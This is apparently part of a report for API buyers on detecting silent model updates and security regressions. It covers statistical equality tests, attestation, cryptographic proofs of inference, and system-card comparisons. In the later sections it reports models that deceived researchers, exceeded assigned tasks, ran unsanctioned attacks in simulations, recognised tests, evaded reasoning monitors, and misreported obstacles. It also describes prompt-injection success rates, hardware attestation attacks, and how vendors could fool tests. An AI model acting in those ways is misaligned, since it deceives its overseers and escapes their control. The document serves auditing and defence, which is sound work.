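A buyer of a model with public weights can run its own copy and compare the vendor's answers with it, using the test in Zhu, Ye and colleagues' *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025). For each of 100 prompts, the test collects one answer from the vendor and 100 from the local copy. It scores each answer by how far down the local model's list of candidates its tokens come, on average, and ranks the vendor's answer among the 100 local ones. If the models are the same, the vendor's answer is equally likely to take any position in the ranking. If too many of the vendor's answers rank near one end, the models probably differ.

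Zhu and colleagues measured statistical power as the vendor replaced a growing share of answers with another model's, and averaged it over all shares from 0 to 100%. The average was 0.39 to 0.64 for copies rounded to 4 bits, but at most 0.13 for copies rounded to 8 bits. Hidden instructions telling the model to ignore its safety rules were much easier to detect, with averages of 0.86 to 0.90.

On live services, the test found clear differences in the Llama models served by Nebius and Novita. Gao's test flagged Hugging Face's Mistral model in every trial, but only because the service left out a space at the start of each answer. When Zhu and colleagues put the space back, the share of trials flagged fell to 21%.

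Honest vendors may use different temperatures, repetition penalties and hidden instructions, and any of these can cause a false alarm. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, reports that when researchers adjusted the thresholds to tolerate such choices, Gao's and Zhu's tests, using 200 requests, no longer detected any cases in which 10% of answers came from another model.

API-TAIL's method finds the temperature that best explains the whole batch, then counts the answers that remain very surprising. It detected 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings, and raised false alarms at most 6.9% of the time on 26 honest endpoints. But it never detected 10% substitution by an older Qwen release when the answers came from the developer's own platform with ordinary settings. That is a serious gap for a buyer concerned about updates, because an update usually replaces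 a model with a closely related one. The method is also designed to ignore many changes to temperature and hidden instructions, which the buyer may want to know about.

### Closed models

Buyers of a closed model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini can only compare its current outputs with samples they collected earlier, so they have to start sampling before a change occurs.

Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, ask models to make simple random choices, such as picking a number, letter or colour. Each model picks some options more often than others, and the pattern differs between models. The tester first records 1,000 answers to each of five such prompts. At each later check, the tester collects 50 new answers per prompt, compares how often each option appears with the original record, and combines the five results into one.

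The method works on closed models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. For the four models that Miao and colleagues studied most closely, it gave the right verdict more than 99.5% of the time. However, they only tested whether it could tell a model from an entirely different one, not from a slightly retrained version, which would be harder to detect. They designed the method for customers of resellers, who can compare the reseller with the official service. A direct customer would have to store reference samples for later comparison when it runs its security tests.

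*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, the tool compares the first tokens of 800 short answers with a stored baseline. In controlled tests with local models, it detected a new version, a different inference engine and 8-bit rounding at the next check. A drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6 took 18 checks to detect. In December 2025 it flagged a change at the vendor Parasail, which confirmed that it had moved to another hardware provider after a machine failed.

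The choice of baseline also affects which changes a monitor can detect. Chauvin's log probability monitor compares each day with the day before, so it could miss a gradual shift. Stability Monitor keeps the same baseline until it flags a change. A buyer should collect baseline samples over several days so that they include the endpoint's ordinary variation.

This table compares the methods. The costs come from different years and price lists, so only large differences between them are meaningful.

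| Method | Access needed | Requests per check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's equality test | Text | 200 to 250 | Up to $0.93 per check |
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities | 1 | $0.14 a year if hourly |
| Border inputs | Text at a very low temperature | 15 | $2.20 a year if hourly |
| Zhu's rank test | Text and a local copy | 100 | Not reported |
| API-TAIL | Text and a local copy | 200 | Under $0.16, plus 2 to 8 minutes on a local chip |
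| Miao's choice test | Text | 250 | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |
| Stability Monitor | Text | 800 | Not reported |

### Telling a change from ordinary variation

OpenAI's system fingerprint can't replace these methods because it varies too much to show reliably when a model has been updated. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, sent OpenAI's models the same request 69,600 times between March and May 2026. The pinned snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different fingerprints, and the most common one appeared in only 10.2% of responses. A buyer who treated every new fingerprint as an update would be testing constantly. OpenAI has also marked the field as deprecated and omits it from its newer interface.

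Chauvin and colleagues detected no change in the same snapshot's log probabilities between June and December 2025. The two periods do not overlap, but the results suggest that most differences between fingerprints have little effect on the answers.

Frequent checks also produce false alarms. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate, run every hour, would raise about 438 false alarms a year. Stability Monitor reduces the problem by accumulating evidence over successive checks, but this does not help when the endpoint itself varies. In November 2025, nearly every check of DeepInfra's version of the model Kimi K2 indicated a change, while the version served by Moonshot, the model's developer, stayed stable. On an endpoint like DeepInfra's, a buyer could hardly distinguish a retrained model from the usual variation.

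*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* reports that classifiers trained to distinguish the answers of four models from those of their 8-bit copies stayed near 50% accuracy, no better than guessing. With randomness switched off, vendors' answers never exactly matched those from the researchers' own copies of the same models. Log probabilities also varied between chips and between software versions. A later version of the paper calls software-only methods "fundamentally unreliable" and recommends trusted hardware instead.

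That conclusion is more convincing for verifying a model's identity than for detecting a change in it. The researchers compared a vendor's output with that of a reference on other machines, so there were always hardware and software differences. A monitor that compares an endpoint's current output with its past output avoids most of these differences, because they affect both equally. This is why log probability tracking can work despite the noise, although a move to new chips can still look like a new model.

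### Partial changes and vendors that recognise the test

A vendor may change the model for only some requests, because of a gradual rollout, a routing fault or a wish to save money. Suppose a share $\rho$ of answers comes from a new model $R$ and the rest from the old model $P$. The discrepancy then shrinks with the square of that share:

$$\text{MMD}\big(P,\,(1-\rho)P+\rho R\big)=\rho^2\,\text{MMD}(P,R)$$

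When only a share $\rho$ of requests is switched, the tester needs roughly $1/\rho^2$ times as many answers to keep the same power as for a complete switch. A 20% share requires 25 times as many. In the experiments in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, the power of Gao's test fell to about 5% at that share, the same as its false-alarm rate. To detect Anthropic's misrouting of 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, a buyer would have needed more than 15,000 times as many answers as for a complete switch. Border inputs and choice tests also compare overall frequencies, so a small share weakens their signal.

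A vendor that can recognise the test prompts could send them to the old model and everything else to a cheaper one. The test would then compare the old model with itself, and no number of requests would reveal the substitution. Any fixed set of prompts has this weakness once the vendor knows the prompts, and a single "x" every hour is easy to notice. Ristea and Mavroudis describe a subtler version, in which a vendor tunes the new model to give the old answers to the expected prompts.

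A buyer can make its test prompts harder for the vendor to recognize by making them look like its normal traffic and changing them regularly. Zhu's test does this by drawing its prompts from real conversations, but Zhu and colleagues have not tested it against a vendor that knows the method. A buyer of a closed model cannot change the prompts so freely, because it needs earlier answers to the same prompts for comparison. It could store answers to several thousand ordinary requests and resend a different few hundred at each check.

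A company that retrains a model or replaces its chips as part of normal maintenance usually has little reason to disguise the effect, and most don't. Chauvin and colleagues argue that getting caught disguising a change would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. These tests are therefore better suited to finding routine changes than deliberate fraud.

### What to do after an alarm

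The same alarm can result from retraining that closes a jailbreak, retraining that opens one, or a harmless move to different chips. The size of the alarm is a poor guide to security, since even a missing space can cause a large one. The buyer should run its regression tests when an alarm goes off.

Chauvin's log probability monitor raised about one alarm per endpoint per year, and at that rate a buyer could afford to test after every alarm. For the company with the email assistant, 3,600 attempts on the changed model would cost about $1,800 at the prices assumed earlier. If an endpoint were so unstable that it triggered an alarm every day, the buyer would do better to change vendors.

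After an unannounced change, the old version may no longer be available for a side-by-side test. The buyer can then only rerun its fixed set of attacks with the same settings and compare the results with those saved from the baseline.

The absence of an alarm is also weak evidence of security. If a vendor loosens a filter that acts only on suspicious text, the model will answer "x" or pick a number exactly as before. The company should therefore also test its assistant with attacks regularly. A weekly run of 100 malicious emails, compared with a baseline of the same size, would detect a rise in attack success from 3% to 15% about four times in five. It would usually miss a rise to 5%.

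## Attestation and cryptographic proof

Statistical tests can only infer a change from a model's answers. Attestation is more direct because a processor signs a statement identifying the software it is running, which can include a hash of the model's weights. Cryptographic proofs can tie an answer to particular weights without requiring trust in the processor's maker.

### One attestation, step by step

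A trusted execution environment is a processor mode that isolates a program from the owner of the machine. The processor encrypts the program's memory with keys that the owner's operating system never receives. Nvidia's recent chips extend this protection to the graphics processors that run large models and to the connections between them, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026).

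Suppose the email company's vendor ran its model in such an environment. The company could check it as follows:

1. When the machine starts, the processor computes a hash of the software it loads, including the inference engine.
2. That software computes a hash of the weights. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) it does this once, at startup, and reuses the result for every answer.
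3. The company sends a random number that it has never used before.
4. The processor signs the hashes together with that number, using a key tied to the chip. The Nvidia chip adds a signed report on its own state.
5. The company checks the signatures against the chip makers' certificates, looks for its random number, and compares the hashes with a published list.

The random number stops the vendor from replaying a statement made before an update. The company must also make sure that the machine it checked is the one that reads its email. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) solves this by having the environment create an encryption key and include its public half in the signed statement. Only that environment can then decrypt the company's requests.

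A server program, not the processor, hashes the model's weights. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026) explains that the buyer can believe the hash because the program is open source and the processor measured it. If the vendor keeps its server code secret, the buyer needs some other reason to trust that code.

When everything matches, the company knows that genuine chips loaded these files, but not that the files are secure. The servers behind Cloudflare's GLM-5.3 leak could have passed such a check, because they ran the software Cloudflare meant to run. Schnabl's design would prevent that kind of leak by giving each user session its own environment with empty memory, but commercial services put many customers on one chip to save money.

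Attestation is more useful for showing that nothing has changed. If every hash matches those from the day the company ran its regression tests, the measured software and weights are unchanged, and the old results still apply to them. Sampling the model's answers cannot establish this. The guarantee does not cover anything that was not measured, such as a safety classifier on another machine or a software library that the server loads later. *Trusted Model Environment* also ties the system prompt to each answer, which would reveal a change in hidden instructions.

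### Linking a hash to a security test

An evaluator can add the missing evidence about security by testing the weights that have a given hash. In the protocol of Schnabl and colleagues, the vendor uploads its encrypted weights to a trusted environment, and an auditor uploads encrypted test questions and code. Neither sees the other's files. The environment runs the tests and signs a statement that ties the score to the hashes of the weights, questions and code. The statement then goes into a public log.

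When a customer later connects to the service, another trusted environment loads the weights, compares their hash with the one in the log, and stops if they differ. Each answer comes with a signed statement linking it to the weights, the customer's prompt and the audit score. Because the audit questions stay secret, the vendor can't train its model on them.

The prototype ran a small Llama model, rounded to 4 bits, in Amazon's enclaves, which had no graphics chips. Schnabl and colleagues sent it 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. On a benchmark of toxic requests, it gave toxic answers in 2.4% of cases, compared with 2.6% for the unrounded model on an ordinary graphics chip. It generated 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on the graphics chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, compared with $0.12. The enclave itself slightly more than doubled the cost, and most of the remaining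 difference came from not using a graphics chip. Schnabl and colleagues expect suitable graphics chips to reduce the overhead to as little as fivefold.

A regression test with 3,600 attempts of 1,000 tokens each would take about 23 days per version at the prototype's speed and about five hours at the graphics chip's speed. Auditing each major release is therefore practical only on graphics chips.

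The protocol also lets an auditor test a copy of the model with rounded weights while the vendor serves the original, with a signed statement that the copy came from the original. Rounding can affect whether the model refuses a request, so a buyer should ask for an audit of the exact weights the vendor will serve it.

Imamura proposes using the same approach to certify secret weights' scores on a prompt-injection benchmark, which is the measurement the email company most needs. Imamura's demonstration was much smaller, running a security scanner on a Python script. The proposal also covers secret server code. One trusted environment compiles the code and signs a statement linking the source to the finished program, and another runs security checks on the same source. The buyer can then connect the running program to the results of those checks without seeing the source or the program.

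A vendor could run many audits and publish only the best result. Imamura therefore advises buyers to specify which audit they require, rather than accept any certificate the vendor offers. For an update, the buyer would require the same attacks, judge and number of tries on the models identified by the old and new hashes, and apply a non-inferiority test to the two scores. The result would not cover any filter or buyer's application left out of the audit.

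### Signed model files and public logs

A publisher can sign a model file the same way it signs a software patch, so that anyone who downloads the file can check who published it and that nobody has altered it since. The signature remains valid even if the publisher later finds a vulnerability in the model, so signing does not stop an operator from running an outdated version.

A signed file is of little use to the buyer of a hosted model, because the vendor could publish that file and run a different one.

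Vendors could also sign their answers, and *AEX* (2026) describes a system for this. The signature lets a customer detect an intermediary that has changed a request or an answer, but it does not prove which weights produced the answer or that no hidden prompt was involved. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that a signed receipt comes from the very party the customer wants to check. Attestation avoids this problem because the signing key belongs to the chip, but the customer then has to trust the chip's maker.

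A transparency log is a public list that accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone remove old ones unnoticed. Imamura describes an earlier proposal for a log of signed claims about source code, builds and reviews. If buyers accept only servers whose attested hashes appear in such a log, a vendor cannot secretly give one customer a special version.

A log would also record every update, including those that caused no problems. Researchers could then compare the number of faulty updates with the total, which they cannot do for hosted models today. Logging a version does not show that it is secure, though, because a vendor can also log the hash of a vulnerable model.

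### Systems in use

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone or Mac. It combines attestation with a public log. The device encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in the log can read it, and outside researchers can inspect that software. Apple designed the system mainly to keep users' data private, and a listed update could still make the model easier to hijack.

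Businesses can also rent trusted environments from the large cloud companies. Nvidia shipped its first graphics chip with this feature in 2023, and by 2024 Amazon, Google and Microsoft were promoting such services for AI, according to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk. In 2025 Schnabl and colleagues still wrote that the lack of support for several graphics chips at once limited model size. Nvidia's Blackwell generation largely removes that obstacle by encrypting the connections between chips. A company could therefore run a large model with public weights on rented machines and check the attestation itself, but it would also have to install security patches itself.

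Customers of the leading closed models generally cannot check whether an answer came from the model the developer names. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) states that users cannot do so today, and Song describes the same gap for closed models in general.

Song writes that Nvidia-style attestation does not extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic also runs Claude on those chips, so it could attest only the requests it sends to Nvidia chips, and would have less freedom to move traffic when demand rises.

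### Attacks on trusted hardware

Attestation is reliable only if the chip's signing key stays secret. In October 2025, researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to the machine could extract such keys and forge attestations, using an attack called TEE.fail. The attacker must place a small device between a memory module and its slot and control the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025). Imamura puts the cost of the equipment at under $1,000.

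The attack worked on current Intel and AMD systems. Two similar attacks a month earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, had worked only with an older type of memory. According to SecurityWeek, the researchers could also break Nvidia's attestation because it depends on an Intel or AMD environment.

Intel (2025) replied that its technology is still not meant to resist physical attacks of this kind. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD took the same position and said it had no plans for a fix. It also reported no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside the laboratory. The researchers suggested software countermeasures but expected them to be expensive.

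The makers' reply is reasonable for customers who fear remote hackers. It is less reassuring when the customer wants to check on the vendor, which may own the machine. Imamura recommends a neutral host, such as a cloud company with tightly controlled data centres. This could work for a vendor that rents its chips, but not for Google, which runs its models in its own data centres.

Physical security at a neutral host would not stop an attack that needs only software. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, cites a 2026 paper on such an attack, which extracts a root secret behind the attestation keys of one generation of AMD server chips. When researchers find a flaw that a chip maker can fix, the maker updates its firmware and revokes certificates for the older version. Audit certificates issued on that version then become invalid, so the auditor has to repeat the tests.

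Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on hardware from several makers, so that a forger would have to break more than one environment. However, this puts the secret weights at greater risk, since breaking any one environment is enough to leak them.

These attacks matter less if the buyer is mainly worried about accidents. A vendor that unknowingly releases a faulty patch has no reason to forge an attestation. When Anthropic misrouted 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests in August 2025, attestation could have identified each misrouted request if the measurement included the server's configuration.

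### Proofs that do not depend on a chip

With a cryptographic proof of inference, the buyer does not need to trust a chip maker. The vendor publishes a commitment, a short code that binds it to one set of weights. It later sends a proof that those weights produced a particular answer, and the buyer checks the proof on an ordinary computer. A proof that reveals nothing about the weights is called a zero-knowledge proof.

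Checking can take far less work than running the model. Most of a model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a vendor claims that $AB=C$, where each matrix has $n$ rows and $n$ columns. Recalculating $AB$ in the usual way takes about $n^3$ multiplications. A checker can instead choose a random column of numbers $r$ and test whether

$$A(Br)=Cr$$

This takes only about $3n^2$ multiplications. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime $p$, a wrong $C$ passes with probability at most $1/p$. Practical systems use a related method that doesn't require the checker to hold the matrices. They link many such checks, from the answer back to the prompt, then compare the weights used with the commitment. The random numbers come from hashing the earlier parts of the proof, so the vendor cannot freely choose ones that would let a wrong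 result pass.

Checking arithmetic only by remainders can let wrong answers pass. If the divisor $p$ is 7, the product $3\times4=12$ leaves a remainder of 5, so a vendor could claim that $3\times4=5$ and pass the check. *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) prevents this by also proving that the numbers in each calculation stay below $p$, which is about two billion in that system.

Anthropic and collaborators at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare released FlashProve, a zero-knowledge system, in November 2026. They tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, a model with 400 billion weights that uses about 17 billion of them for each token. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*, reports that Maverick had been the subject of just one previous proof, which needed 14.3 hours to cover 1,000 tokens. The table below compares FlashProve with Solberg's system. Most of the FlashProve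 figures come from Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, and Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*; the rest come from Solberg.

| | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model | 400 billion weights | 32 billion weights |
| Proving time per token, on one chip | 9 ms in batches of 24 requests, 57 ms for a single request | 23 ms for a single request |
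| Extra computing | 72 to 94 times normal serving | 41 to 50 times its own integer version |
| Proof size | 19 MB for 1,024 tokens | 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Longest text proved | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Most likely next token differs from the ordinary model's | 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two tests | 13.7% of positions |

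By default, a FlashProve proof shows only that one token is the model's most likely continuation of the preceding text. An optional setting checks every token of an answer, but less strictly. Solberg proves every token, including the random choices and the decision to stop. But about 20,000 of Solberg's proofs would reveal a closed model's weights, so the system suits only models whose weights are already public.

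Both systems require integer arithmetic, and neither proves anything about the version a vendor normally serves. To prove its answers, a vendor would have to serve an integer version, and moving customers to it would be an update that could itself weaken security. Solberg found that two integer models stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on general-knowledge and mathematics tests, but such tests do not measure resistance to attacks.

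FlashProve's commitment takes about 39 minutes to prepare and covers roughly 16 million requests, after which the vendor needs a new one. Commitments hide the weights, so a buyer could not tell from the new one alone whether the vendor had retrained the model. The vendor would also have to prove that the old and new commitments are to the same weights.

The team wrote machine-checked proofs of FlashProve's main security properties, partly because Claude, whose choices can be hard to audit, helped build it. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic does not promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running program match exactly. A fault in the verifier could therefore make it accept a false proof.

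The same technique could prove the result of a security test. The auditor would publish its attacks, the vendor would prove which answers the model gave, and anyone could count how many attacks had succeeded. At FlashProve's speed, 3,600 attacks of 1,000 tokens each would take about nine hours on one chip and produce 68 GB of proofs. A vendor could do that for every major release. But each attack on an agent that reads a mailbox may take 50,000 tokens, far beyond FlashProve's limit. Imamura considers such proofs too expensive for heavier audits, such as having an AI model review source code, and so prefers trusted hardware.

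### Checking a sample of the work

A vendor can reduce the cost by proving only part of its computation. Song proposes committing to a full record of how the ordinary model produced an answer, then proving a random selection of steps. The record includes hidden prompts and hidden reasoning, which stay secret. If a share $\sigma$ of the work is wrong, the chance that $k$ random checks all miss it is

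$$(1-\sigma)^k$$

With $\sigma=0.5$ and $k=105$, this probability is $2^{-105}$. Even a vendor that tried $2^{64}$ times to find a favourable selection would succeed with probability of only about $2^{-41}$.

At that setting, a vendor could still falsify just under half of the work or replace just under half of the tokens. The setting is strict enough to detect a vendor that answers entirely with a cheaper model. But one altered token can change the recipient of an email, and Song's guarantee explicitly excludes such small changes. The current version also does not cover external safety classifiers, although a vendor could commit to them separately. Song's main demonstration used a model with 0.6 billion weights and took about 450 seconds.

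Another approach is to recompute a sample of answers. With TOPLOC, the vendor stores compact codes of the model's internal activations as it answers, and someone with the weights can later repeat the calculation and compare. The comparison needs some tolerance because, as Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains, identical requests can produce different answers even at temperature zero. Song notes that this approach requires the weights and the full prompt, including any hidden instructions. An auditor could have these, but a customer of a closed model does not.

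Recomputation is much better than statistical tests at finding rare faults because it checks each answer individually. If 0.8% of answers come from the wrong system and the check recognises every one, checking 373 random answers gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. The vendor must store its codes before it learns which answers the auditor will choose; otherwise, it could recompute those answers correctly afterward.

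*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) also proposes a method that uses two competing servers. If the servers disagree about an answer, they compare their results halfway through the calculation to see which half contains the disagreement, then repeat with that half. About 40 rounds can narrow a trillion steps down to one, which a referee can check with little computation. At least one server has to be honest, and both need the same weights, so a vendor that keeps its weights private would have to share them with another company or an auditor.

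### Secret filters and frequent changes

Vendors can have their weights checked without disclosing them, because a hash reveals almost nothing about a large file and an auditor can test secret weights inside a trusted environment. This addresses a common objection that vendors, who keep their weights and filters secret, will never allow such checks. Filters and routers are harder to check because they often run on separate machines, each of which would need its own attestation. Publishing a new hash for every filter change would also let attackers see when the defences had changed, but not how.

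Frequent changes are a more serious problem. Cloudflare's *Smaller, faster, safer* describes compressing the weights of GLM 5.2 from 705 GB to 421 GB by rounding them from 8 bits to 4. Cloudflare reads prompts with the 8-bit weights and writes answers with the 4-bit ones, so a single request to one named model uses two sets of weights with different hashes. The two sets' scores on ability tests differed by at most about 0.8 percentage points, but these tests do not measure resistance to attacks.

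A larger vendor could have many more combinations. Three kinds of chip, two levels of precision and four releases of the inference engine would make 24, and running a full security audit on each would be expensive. An auditor could run the full audit whenever the weights change and smaller tests on the other combinations.

A new hash could then alert buyers to a change and, unlike a statistical monitor, show which measured component was different. When Anthropic added its watermark in November 2026, for example, separate hashes for the weights and the sampling code would have shown that only the sampling code had changed. Buyers could have rerun their null tests without suspecting a new model.

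Urgent security patches cannot wait for an audit. A vendor could add the patched version's hash to the public log immediately and the test results a few days later. The email company would have to decide in advance how long its assistant may use an unaudited version, and whether the assistant may send email during that time.

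## Vendor reports, outside audits and contract terms

A hash identifies a model version but does not show whether it is secure, and customers of the leading closed models cannot yet check the hash. Most buyers depend on their own tests and on documents written by others for evidence about an update's security. Before relying on a figure in such a document, a buyer needs to know who ran the test, which version they tested, which filters were on, and whether they ran the same test on the old version.

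### Comparing versions from system cards

A system card is the safety report that a vendor publishes with a new model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the new model's resistance to prompt injection with its predecessor's, which the independent studies of successive versions did not do. OpenAI used GPT-Red, an automated attacker, to plant malicious instructions in material the models read. These attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.21% of the time against GPT-6 Astra.

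The security company Gray Swan tested the same two models with 1,810 attacks from its contests in hijacking AI agents. An attacker with 15 attempts at each scenario succeeded at least once in an estimated 27.0% of scenarios with GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5% with GPT-6 Astra. The attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, before either model came out, so Gray Swan probably did not choose them for their success against the older one. OpenAI describes the tested Astra as "safeguards-enabled" but does not give Sol's configuration, so filters may account for part of the gap.

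OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks puts older models at a disadvantage. Attacker models generated the prompts to defeat earlier GPT versions, and OpenAI acknowledges that this lowers their scores. OpenAI also ran the test without production filters, so the results apply to the model alone, not the service customers use.

To compare versions that no single card covers, a buyer has to combine figures from several documents, as the next table does for OpenAI's indirect prompt-injection tests. The GPT-5.6 rates come from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The GPT-6 Sol and Luna rates are calculated from resistance scores that 鲍 quotes in *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn.

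| Model | Attack success, GPT-5.6 | Attack success, GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Astra | No such model | 0.21% |
| Sol | 3.77% | 2.87% |
| Luna (the cheapest) | 2.94% | 4.20% |

Luna appears to have got worse. If the email company's 10,000 malicious messages a month succeeded at these rates, moving from GPT-5.6 Luna to GPT-6 Luna would mean 126 more hijackings a month. But OpenAI may have changed the test in between. In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI warns that scores on another group of tests are generally not comparable across cards, because its policies, datasets and graders change. The figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was the same in August and September, which suggests that this test stayed the same for at least that long. Only OpenAI can settle this, by running both Luna models on the same attacks.

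Even within one card, the scores for the older model may not be for the version a customer has pinned. OpenAI states that its comparison scores may come from later versions of earlier models. It also drops tests once recent models score near the top, and has dropped two older prompt-injection tests for this reason. If a later model regressed on either test, the card would not show it.

Cards can change after publication too. OpenAI published its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) on July 9 and added new prompt-injection figures on August 3. It corrected health scores in the GPT-6 Astra card 19 days after release because it had misconfigured the tests. A buyer who relies on a figure should save a dated copy of the card and check its change log.

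### What the GPT-6.2 documents show

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol on November 17, 2026, along with the *GPT-6.2 System Card* (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* and Mowshowitz's (2026) blog review of the card, *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, report mixed results compared with GPT-6 Astra.

| Behaviour tested | GPT-6.2 Astra compared with GPT-6 Astra |
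|---|---|
| Improper actions in simulated workplace tasks | Fewer |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Worse, so OpenAI adjusted when the model refuses |
| Reporting obstacles, such as a missing file | Worse in two tests |
| Signs of recognising that it is being tested | More |
| Evading monitors that read its reasoning | Better at evading in some tests |

OpenAI deserves credit for publishing the declines, which a buyer could not easily have measured. The adjustment to refusals is harder to interpret because, as in Franco's tests of the Fable models, a lower attack success rate may result only from the model answering less often. Mowshowitz describes the regression as only partly mitigated.

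The fourth row makes the other rows less reliable as evidence, because a newer model that more often recognises when it is being tested could match the older model's scores even if its behaviour outside tests has got worse. Mowshowitz interprets the similar alignment scores this way, though the size of the effect is unknown.

SecureBio, an outside evaluator of biological risks from AI, found another regression before release. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes tests of whether the model would help someone evade the screening that DNA manufacturers apply to orders. SecureBio received access to an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra on October 26. With OpenAI's biology classifiers switched off, that version refused 2.1% of the requests, whereas earlier pre-release models, including GPT-6 Astra, had refused all of them.

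SecureBio reported this on October 30, and on November 6 OpenAI supplied a changed version that refused every request. All the versions with production filters had already refused every request. A customer testing the live service would therefore have measured a 100% refusal rate before and after the regression, and would not have known that one of two layers of protection had almost disappeared. The loss would have mattered once someone got past the classifiers or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer.

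The retest shows that OpenAI fixed the behaviour SecureBio had reported. It is weaker evidence about other dangerous biology requests, because both rounds used the same benchmark. A second benchmark that OpenAI did not know about would have shown whether the fix extended to those requests.

### The model OpenAI did not release

A vendor's release tests are worth more to a buyer if a bad result can stop a release. On September 28, 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was planned for October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The model had tried to deceive researchers and had acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).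 OpenAI had expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without help, so shelving it was probably a loss for the company.

Outsiders could check that OpenAI did not offer a model of that name, but not the scores, the threshold it missed, or whether GPT-6.2 Astra later passed the same tests at the same threshold. OpenAI could let them check these by publishing both models' results side by side. The decision covered only one model in the 6.1 family, since OpenAI published a card for the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra on October 26.

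OpenAI has also released models with known regressions. In its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, it reported that GPT-5.2 Instant did worse on a jailbreak test than GPT-5.1 Instant. It attributed some of the difference to grading errors and the rest to a real regression on requests about illegal activity, which it promised to investigate "for future updates". OpenAI has since tightened its requirements and acknowledged in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that this slows releases. Customers still can't tell how large a security regression would now block a release.

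### Outside testers

Testers who choose their own scenarios can reach the opposite conclusion from the vendor. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking exercises with a forbidden shortcut nearby. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the shortcut in 55.4% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, which OpenAI counted as a sign of better alignment. The UK's AI Security Institute ran its own simulated hacking exercises before the release and found that GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol (AISI, *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026).

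Different scenarios probably explain the disagreement, since both teams had switched off the cybersecurity filters. OpenAI's test had two planted targets, while the institute used language models to simulate whole environments with many possible targets. OpenAI cautions that its result is weak evidence about other tasks. A buyer who read only the vendor's card would have missed the disagreement.

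The institute published its findings on September 28, which was 25 days after OpenAI released the model. SecureBio published its report 15 days after the release of GPT-6.2 Astra. These evaluators can help a vendor fix a model before launch, but customers who switch on launch day do so before the results are published.

Government testers have also found and retested security flaws. In September 2025, OpenAI described work with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation on ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer for its user. The center's researchers combined two software vulnerabilities with an attack that hijacked the model. The combined attack worked about half the time, and it let them control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The UK institute repeatedly attacked OpenAI's safeguards against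 biological misuse as the company strengthened them. A buyer learns more from repeated testing like this than from a single test, because the attackers can adapt to each fix.

Outside tests of a model's abilities do not measure its vulnerability, though they are easy to misread that way. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) measured how well OpenAI's models can break into a simulated company network with safeguards off. The results do not show how easily a malicious email could hijack the models.

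### Do small updates get the same tests?

OpenAI publishes security tests for some modest updates. GPT-6 Sol and Luna first appeared on September 22, 2026, in an appendix to the GPT-6 Astra card. Fifteen days later, their October versions got a separate report, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), with sections on jailbreaks and prompt injection. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also covers both for GPT-6.1 Terra, but unlike the October report, it has no separate section on jailbreaks that unfold over several messages.

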